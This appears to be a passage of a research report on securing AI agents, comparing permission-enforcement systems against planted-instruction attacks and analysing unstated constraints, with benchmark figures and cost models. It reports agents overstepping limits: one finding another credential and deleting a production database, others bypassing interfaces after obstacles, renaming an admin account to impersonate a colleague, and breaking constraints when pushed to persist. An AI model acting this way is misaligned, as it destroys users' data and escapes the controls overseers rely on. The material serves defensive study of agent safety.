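| Progent | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | Little change | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| Progent | ASB, with GPT-4o | Little change | 70.3% → 3.9% |
| CaMeL | AssetOpsBench for tasks and MultiAgentDojo for attacks, average of five models | 21.6 points lower | 12.9% → 0.2% |
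| SEAGENT | API-Bank for tasks and AgentDojo for attacks | 73.0% → 68.3% | 39.1% → 0% |

AgentDojo consists of everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with an attacker's instructions planted in the data. The CaMeL figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which tested teams of agents, each protected by CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original test on AgentDojo, stopped nearly all attacks and kept task performance comparable.

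The SEAGENT figures for tasks are the average share of correct tool calls. Correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks that required two tools, although it rose by two points on tasks that required one and by 11 points on tasks that required three or more. Refusals may not be the main reason for the drop. When the researchers merged each conversation into a single request and turned off SEAGENT's memory component, the drop on two-tool tasks was smaller, from 79.3% to 71.3%, and SEAGENT blocked only two legitimate tasks in the whole test. In both tasks, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labeled as unverified, before trying to record health data or book an appointment.

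The fourth system, MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), starts with no permissions, calculates the smallest set that the agent's plan requires, and asks the user to grant whatever is missing. Its evaluation covered ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, but measured excess permissions, delays and prompts instead of completed tasks or prevented attacks.

### Tasks that require a change of plan

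Progent's small effect on AgentDojo tasks may be due more to the tasks than to Progent. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it sees new information. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill stored in a named file reads the file and sends the money, and a system can predict both steps from the request.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning. They take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve more tools. With no attacks, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

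| Model | No enforcement | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% |

Progent struggled to choose the right permissions from the larger set of tools, and its errors accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. CaMeL stopped every attack, but it couldn't add steps that its original program lacked. Stopping every attack doesn't show that an agent is still useful, because a disabled agent would do the same.

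These results probably overstate what a deployer would lose today. The researchers used an earlier version of Progent and older models, and they told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. In the October 2026 tests of CaMeL, the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points on AssetOpsBench, compared with an average of 21.6. The policy on individual tool calls was trivial in these tests. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data, so the loss came mainly from reduced exploration.

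Stronger models may also gain less from enforcement. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for most of the average benefit. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* warns that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to show how GPT-5.5 would do against a determined attacker.

### Prompts, preparation and computing

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to an agent using Gmail. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of the roughly 500 requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was, or between one and just over three prompts a day. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. In *LivePI* (2026), a policy gate reviewed 0.89% of an agent's tool calls on 123 everyday tasks and blocked 0.11%. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used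 to rank the systems, but they show that enforcement doesn't have to interrupt people constantly. Frequent prompts may also protect users less than they appear to, since users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts.

Running the checks takes little time compared with deciding what they should allow. MiniScope added 1–6% to response times. For requests that involved several applications, the agent took about 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 4.9 without it. When GPT-5 chose the permissions instead, the same requests took 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents more each. SEAGENT's policy checks took a few thousandths of a second, but its memory component added about 35% to the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) on short tasks.

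Preparation also takes human work. The researchers who tested SEAGENT had a model label every tool and then checked the labels by hand. CaMeL needs a description of the data each tool returns, because its planning model writes the program before seeing any output. Progent can write its own rules, but handwritten ones reduced successful attacks on ASB from 3.9% to zero. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them.

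### Planted instructions and ordinary mistakes

The losses in task completion apply to ordinary use because the agents were doing legitimate work. The figures for prevented attacks don't transfer as easily to an agent that misunderstands its user. SEAGENT's design assumes that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them to. If a user asks an agent to remove "the old one" and it deletes the wrong branch, SEAGENT's rules against untrusted text won't catch the mistake, because no untrusted text influenced the agent.

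CaMeL has a similar limit. If its planning model interprets "clean up" as "erase", the interpreter runs the mistaken program as written. Committing to a plan early can also cause mistakes. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period. The requesting agent was following a program written before the data arrived, so it could continue without detecting the substitution.

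Progent should stop some ordinary mistakes, especially calls to tools unrelated to the request. But the model that writes its rules may misread the request in the same way as the agent. MiniScope explicitly covers model errors, such as an agent misreading an instruction and deleting important emails, yet it works out permissions from the agent's plan. If the plan includes a mistaken deletion, the smallest set of permissions that allows the plan will include deletion. The user can then prevent the loss only by refusing the permission prompt, which won't appear if they have already granted that permission permanently.

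### When to withhold a permission

A deployer can weigh the cost of denials against the harm they prevent. It should withhold a permission when

chance the task needs it × cost of a denial < chance of misuse × loss from misuse.

Suppose an agent needs to delete databases in 2% of its tasks, and each denial costs $50 of an employee's time. Withholding the permission then costs an average of $1 per task. If the agent would misuse the permission in 0.01% of tasks, with a loss of $100,000 each time, granting it costs an average of $10 per task, so the deployer should withhold it.

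Granting the permission becomes the better choice if the agent needs it in more than 20% of tasks, or if a denial costs more than $500, perhaps because it leaves a service offline overnight. Granting it is also better if misuse occurs in fewer than 0.001% of tasks, or if backups reduce the loss to less than $10,000.

A permission gate is a third option. Suppose each check costs $2, and the gate misses 17% of misuses and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate uses. With a denial still costing $50 and misuse still occurring in 0.01% of tasks, the average costs per task are:

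| Situation | Grant | Withhold | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in 2% of tasks, loss of $100,000 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $1.79 |
| Needed in 40% of tasks, loss of $100,000 | $10.00 | $20.00 | $3.50 |
| Needed in 40% of tasks, loss of $1,000 | $0.10 | $20.00 | $1.82 |

The gate is best in the middle row, where the agent often needs a dangerous permission. In the first row, the gate would have to miss fewer than about 9% of misuses to beat withholding the permission. In the last row, the burden of checks and false blocks outweighs the harm the gate prevents.

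The rule treats permissions one at a time, but some are dangerous only in combination, such as access to private files and access to the network. It also assumes that an agent will stop or ask for help when it is denied a permission. When the PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem, it found another token and deleted a database, and a denial that leads to that kind of loss costs far more than $50.

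The chance of misuse is the hardest number to estimate. A company whose agents complete 10,000 tasks without any misuse can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 0.03%, but the expected loss could still be up to $30 a task. The true rate could also be so low that granting the permission is the better choice. When the possible loss is very large, a clean record of that length isn't enough to decide whether to grant the permission.

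### Why permissions tend to widen

Suppose a team's agents do 100 tasks a week under the conditions in the first row of the table. If the team withholds the permission, it will deal with about two denials a week, which will cost $5,200 a year. If it grants the permission, its expected losses are $52,000 a year, but they come as one disaster about every two years. The chance of avoiding a disaster in the first year is 59%, so most teams that grant the permission will have fewer interruptions that year and see no sign that they made a mistake.

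A team that withholds a permission gets complaints about the denials but never learns which disasters it avoided. Each complaint is a reason to widen access, and nothing comparable prompts anyone to narrow it again. Oso's *How to prevent over permissioned agents* describes developers who grant broader access when tool calls fail, to get a demonstration working, and then leave that access in place when the product launches. In its words, "more access shows up automatically while less access requires an explicit decision". Oso sells permission-management software, so it has an interest in the problem, but its account fits the incentives teams face.

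People may also remove the restrictions altogether. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is psychological acceptability, the idea that protection should be easy to use. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to agents and warns that users tend to avoid burdensome security measures or turn them off.

Phone apps and cloud accounts offered similar choices before agents did. MiniScope borrows its prompts from phones, where a user can allow an action once or always. In the Gmail simulation, a user who always chose "Always allow" saw prompts only until the agent had every permission it used. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an analyst can check a phone app's fixed code to see whether the app needs the permissions it requests, whereas an agent's tasks keep changing.

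Apps that connect to cloud accounts often request more access than they use. *OAuthHub* (2026) found that Canvas, a platform for school courses, requested full access to users' Google Drive files but read only the files that students chose to submit. Slack's add-on for Google Drive could see, edit and delete every file and create new ones, although it needed only to create files and change who could see them. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary permissions.

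Agents have also been given more access than they need. Zhu and colleagues examined nine connectors that let ChatGPT or Claude use outside services, and found that six requested more permissions than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although ChatGPT presented the connector as read-only. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might need, whatever the task.

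These examples show excess access at one point in time, so they don't prove that it grew. The *OAuthHub* analysis suggests that some of it comes from Google's scopes being too coarse for even a careful developer to ask for less, rather than from permissions growing. But if permissions do tend to widen, a deployer can counter this by making them expire by default, so that someone has to decide to keep them.

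### The cost of narrowing goals instead

Withholding a permission makes an agent less useful mainly on the tasks that need it, while narrowing the agent's goals takes human time on every task. With narrower goals, a person has to divide the work, write more requests and carry results from one request to the next.

Suppose a person could hand over a project of 100 documents and access rights in one request that takes ten minutes to write, or in 20 requests that cover five items each and take five minutes each. The narrow requests take 90 more minutes. At $60 an hour, that is $90 per handover, even if checking the finished work takes equally long either way. The narrow requests would therefore have to prevent at least $90 in expected losses to be worth it. Preventing all misuse of the database permission in the earlier example would save only $10, but narrowing a goal can reduce the misuse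 of many permissions at once. If the agent held ten permissions that dangerous, the expected loss would be $100, and narrowing would pay for itself if it prevented more than 90% of that.

Least privilege also limits the work a user can delegate. Someone who asks an agent to find out why a service is slow can't divide the job into narrow repairs without first knowing the cause, and finding the cause may be most of the job. An agent that sees only five documents at a time may also miss a contradiction between the third and the ninetieth. Clearing the agent's memory before each request makes this worse. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that comments on a software issue and then receives a request to summarize it. Erasing the agent's context between the two requests is the secure choice, but the agent then loses what it had learned.

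Making a request more precise usually sacrifices much less usefulness than making it narrower. On banking tasks in *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when it was fully specified. In the study of permission checkers, adding a sentence or so about ownership and environment ended out-of-scope actions and raised task completion, without reducing the work the user delegated.

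But users can be precise only about what they already know. Paying a named bill is easy to specify, and a system can predict the permissions it requires, so neither tight permissions nor a narrow goal makes the agent much less useful. If the agent has to work out the steps as it goes, tight permissions may stop it partway, as in AgentDyn, and a narrow goal requires a person to work out the steps first.

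## What permitted actions can still damage, and what narrower goals add

An agent that has only the permissions its task needs can still use them badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's account on the company chat and renamed that account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

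The task didn't require an administrator's rights, so least privilege would have prevented the renaming. But the agent had to be able to send a message, and that permission also let it send a wrong one. The agent also needed to notice that no answer was coming and look for Alex Turner again, which no restriction could have made it do. Many unstated constraints concern work that the agent has to be able to do, so removing permissions can't enforce them.

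### Prohibitions, standards and duties

Unstated constraints come in three types. A prohibition puts an object or an operation off limits. A standard governs how the agent does something it is allowed to do. A duty requires an action the request doesn't mention, such as a check beforehand or a clean-up afterward.

Suppose a user asks an agent to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, use this request as an example of an unstated privacy constraint, because the thread may contain internal comments on pricing. The table adds two more constraints that the user would probably expect:

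| Constraint | Type | What permissions can do |
|---|---|---|
| Do not forward other threads or write to anyone else | Prohibition | Allow only this thread and this address |
| Remove the internal comments on pricing | Standard | Nothing, because the agent has to write the message |
| Confirm that the address belongs to the vendor | Duty | Nothing, unless someone makes the check a condition for sending |

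The types differ most when nobody has thought of a constraint. Fail-safe defaults deny access to a file that everyone forgot, but standards and duties have no such default, so the agent can send the pricing comments if nobody thinks of them.

The boundary between the types depends partly on how fine the permissions are. Writing to the wrong person is a misuse of a permitted tool if the agent can email anyone, but it becomes impossible if the tool accepts only one address. A system can also enforce some duties. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) mentions usage control, an extension of access control that adds obligations and conditions. A system with usage control could refuse to send the thread until the agent had looked up the vendor's address. But someone would have to think of the check first, and the agent could still misread the result.

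Taking away permissions can prevent an agent from doing its duty. *AgentDoG2* (2026) lists revoking temporary access among the duties that agents leave undone. An agent that grants a contractor access for a day and then loses its own permission to manage access can't revoke the contractor's access.

Designers of access controls accept that these controls can't guarantee good work. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access control system for agents, calls access control "necessary but insufficient" and notes that it can keep an agent within its permissions but can't ensure the correct action. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction when classifying agents' failures. An agent that books a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison has exceeded its authorization, while one that makes a requested bank transfer without confirming the account and amount has skipped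 a necessary step.

### How many failures permissions could prevent

Researchers have barely measured how often each type of constraint causes trouble. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, points out that an agent may misuse a permission it already holds. It also found that a study measuring overeager actions had not tested whether access controls would have stopped them.

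Wang, Wen and colleagues provide the closest estimate. They traced 95 failed runs back to the first error, which in 42% of the runs was a wrong decision made with adequate information. They also judged which safeguards could have addressed the error, often naming several for one run. Rules enforced during the run could have addressed it in 32% of cases, while scope rules and a task contract fixed at the start could have done so in 67%. An independent judge reading the evidence that the agent had ignored could have addressed it in 74%.

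These figures probably understate the value of restrictions. In 92 of the runs, the agent never acted on a shared or outside system, so it had little chance to do the kind of damage that restrictions prevent. The runs were also ones in which the agent failed to complete its task, which can happen without breaking a constraint. A language model made the judgments, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

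An audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) is more favorable to restrictions. A judge model flagged 65 unsafe actions in long runs, all of them unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible. But an agent can take an unnecessary action with a permission it needs, as when the folder agent deletes the credentials file. The number of flagged actions also varied considerably between judges.

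### Missed requirements with at most 20 actions

*Implicit Intelligence* tests agents with very few available actions. Its 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone with three to five apps or settings, each offering two to four actions, so an agent has about 20 actions at most. Each scenario has a simple request and usually three to five requirements, most of which the user doesn't state. The agent can find what it needs to know by exploring the phone, but it can't ask the user. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios.

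In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The agent can choose from 14 actions. It has to connect the AirPods, switch to mono audio so that both earbuds play the full sound, and center the balance so that one isn't much louder than the other. It also has to keep the podcast playing, although switching to mono pauses it. Across 11 models, 89% switched to mono but only 11% centered the balance as well.

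More serious failures followed the same pattern. When asked to export a youth sports roster for a tournament organizer, agents included the children's home addresses. When archiving old documents, 68% of agents didn't check which files were awaiting legal review. In 64% of the cases where the request implied that a change should be temporary, agents didn't plan to undo it.

In these results, an agent with very few actions often still faces several unstated constraints, most of which are standards or duties. This is evidence against a pure action-space view, on which such an agent should face few. In the exposure model, r is small but m is not. Removing more actions would often make things worse, because the agent has to be able to change the balance in order to center it.

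However, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised draft scenarios to make leading models fail, and kept a scenario only if at least one such model scored 70% or less and at least one met every requirement. The 48.3% therefore doesn't show how often agents miss requirements in ordinary use. Every scenario also has a small action space, so the benchmark can't show what a larger one would add. An agent with all 303 iPhone actions used to build the scenarios might face many more prohibitions. Most constraints could still come from the available actions, as a moderate action-space view holds.

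Agents may skip checks and backups because skipping them usually causes no harm. *TAP* (2026) describes SafeTask, a set of simulated tasks in which the request never mentions checking or backing up. The shortcut takes two tool calls in nearly every task, while the careful path typically takes seven. In the typical task with a single hidden hazard, the hazard is present in one run in ten, so an agent that never checks avoids harm in the other nine. A user who judges the agent by its results would rarely see a reason to object.

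### Unclear goals and unclear limits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, compared what happens when a request leaves out the goal with what happens when it leaves out the limits. They wrote a full version of each of 48 tasks, along with versions that made the goal, the background information or the limits ambiguous or left them out. Five models attempted every version in four frameworks, for a total of 20,160 runs. The results for goals and limits were:

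| What the request left unclear | Task completed | Agent stayed within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

An unclear goal mostly stopped agents from finishing, but they rarely did anything off limits. Without clear limits, they finished about as often as before but usually did something off limits. Even with a clear goal, agents therefore still needed to be told what to leave alone.

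Most of the violations were breaches of prohibitions. In one task, the agent has to find three meeting times and draft an invitation, but it also has tools that open a private profile and a packet of protected credentials. It needs neither, so a deployer could have removed both tools without affecting the work. AM-Bench therefore supports least privilege for this type of constraint.

The 4.7% figure exaggerates how badly agents behave when a user simply forgets to mention a limit. In the meeting task, the version without limits also told the agent to use any "readiness or validation material" that appeared useful, so an agent that opened the packet was partly following instructions. The warning that the material was sensitive was also missing from the tool descriptions.

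Agents were also much better at asking about goals than about limits. Huang and colleagues made an estimate that assumed every agent that asked a question then did as well as it had with the full request. The share of runs that completed the task within the limits would rise by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but by only about three when the limits were unclear. An agent can't easily proceed without a goal, but it may have no reason to stop and ask about missing limits.

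### What shorter, narrower tasks add

Narrowing a task helps in three ways that restricting permissions doesn't. The task can name its target, which more than halved violations in the experiment by Ji and colleagues. The result is small enough for a person to check. And the agent takes fewer steps, so fewer small mistakes in permitted work can accumulate.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that damage can accumulate. The researchers gave models real documents from 52 kinds of work and asked for pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one. Any difference from the original ledger is damage. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and could only return edited documents, so they had about as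 few permitted actions as possible.

After 20 edits, three of the strongest models at the time had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Most of the damage came from a few large errors. For GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had at least one such error after two edits and 55.2% after 20. GPT-5.4 also preserved longer documents less well. Its score for preserving content over 20 edits was 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for those of about 10,000.

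Permissions can't prevent this damage, because the agent has to be able to edit the document. Shorter requests alone wouldn't have prevented it either, because each edit was already a separate request in a new session, and the errors carried over through the documents. Someone would have had to check each result and restore a good copy. The study measures only how well models preserve documents, not whether they respect unstated constraints in general. Newer models probably do better, and most of the models tested already preserved Python code almost perfectly.

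A longer task may also make each step riskier. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), among runs with no earlier error, the small model Qwen3-8B made an error in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs if the task ended at step 24, but in 13.4% if it continued to step 48. If agents doing office work behave similarly, splitting a ten-hour job into ten one-hour jobs would reduce the total risk, even if nobody checks the results in between. In the earlier example, where the risk built up evenly, such a split gave almost no benefit.

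But tests of robots suggest that splitting a long task into shorter ones may not make it safer. *SafeManip* (2026) found that robots violated at least one safety rule in 12% of runs on the simplest tasks and 60% on the longest. Yet on longer tasks, they entered an unsafe state less often per event that could lead to one. This suggests that long tasks were riskier mainly because they contained more opportunities for error, which splitting a task doesn't remove. The long tasks also involved different work from the short ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

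No published experiment appears to have varied only the length of a task, with the agent's permissions fixed, and counted the unstated constraints the agent broke. The evidence shows that mistakes made within an agent's permissions accumulate over long jobs, but not how much safer the agent would be doing the same work in shorter jobs.

The benefit of checking between short tasks depends on how the person checks. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents long operations tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a documented constraint. Making the agents more persistent raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with the agent or expressed trust in it, and returned to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing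 the next. A person who approves each short task without questioning it may therefore gain little from dividing the work.

### Limits that an agent can ignore

A defender of least privilege can reply that a narrowly worded task limits an agent only if the agent follows the wording, whereas a missing permission limits it either way. The PocketOS agent had a narrow task in staging and still deleted a production database. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports similar behavior on long computer tasks. In about 33% of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface that a user would see, often after running into an obstacle.

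Agents often ignore explicit limits as well. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under stated constraints, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the cases. Models commonly broke limits on the number of tool calls, which software could easily enforce by counting the calls and refusing any beyond the limit.

Agents can also become less likely to follow instructions as a session gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models formatting rules during a debugging session. Mistral Large 3 followed a rule against bullet points in 73% of responses at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it always included a required incident number. The rules were trivial, and compliance barely fell in one model, Gemma 4 31B, so agents may follow rules about deleting data more consistently than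 these formatting rules.

Removing tools might also help an agent follow its remaining instructions better. In the same study, adding descriptions of 20 unused cloud tools to the session raised violations by 12.7 percentage points in one model and 7.3 in another. Most of that increase came from the content of the descriptions rather than the extra text alone.

Developers can make instructions more durable by keeping them unchanged when an agent's earlier work is summarized. Like the experiment by Ying and colleagues, *Governance Decay* (2026) found that agents broke rules that were missing from such summaries. Keeping the rules unchanged reduced violations to zero and took up only about 47 tokens.

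The reply is convincing for prohibitions, but it doesn't help with standards for how a permitted action is done. Withholding permissions can't make an agent remove the pricing comments from a thread it has to forward. An instruction to remove them may fail, but the user's main alternative is to read the message before it goes out.

### Narrow requests with small permission sets

The two responses work better together because the smallest sufficient set of permissions depends on the task. The request to forward one thread could run as follows:

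1. The user names the thread and the vendor.
2. The system lets the agent read only that thread and write only to that vendor's address.
3. The system refuses to send anything until the agent has confirmed the address in the company's contact list.
4. The user reads the draft and looks for anything the vendor shouldn't see.

Because of the permissions, the user also doesn't have to check whether the agent uploaded the thread or wrote to somebody else, so she can concentrate on the text. If she had asked the agent to handle all correspondence with vendors, it would have needed access to much of her mailbox and permission to write to many addresses, and she would have had far more to read.

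A numerical example shows how the benefits combine. Suppose an agent has to forward ten threads to ten different vendors. There are 40 prohibitions on touching unrelated things, ten against sending a thread to one of the other vendors, and 20 standards and duties, two for each message. The agent breaks each constraint in 0.5% of jobs. If the user makes ten separate requests, she reads each draft and catches half of the errors in its address, its content or the checks behind it. The expected numbers of violations per 1,000 jobs are:

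| Setup | Unrelated things | Wrong vendor | Standards and duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access, one request | 200 | 50 | 100 | 350 |
| Access to the ten threads and addresses, one request | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Broad access, ten reviewed requests | 200 | 25 | 50 | 275 |
| Access to one thread and address at a time, ten reviewed requests | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Restricting access alone prevents 200 violations, and narrowing the requests alone prevents 75. Doing both prevents 300, 25 more than the sum, because the system can limit the agent to one address only if the request covers one vendor. The 50 remaining violations all involve standards or duties, so reducing them would take a more careful agent or reader.
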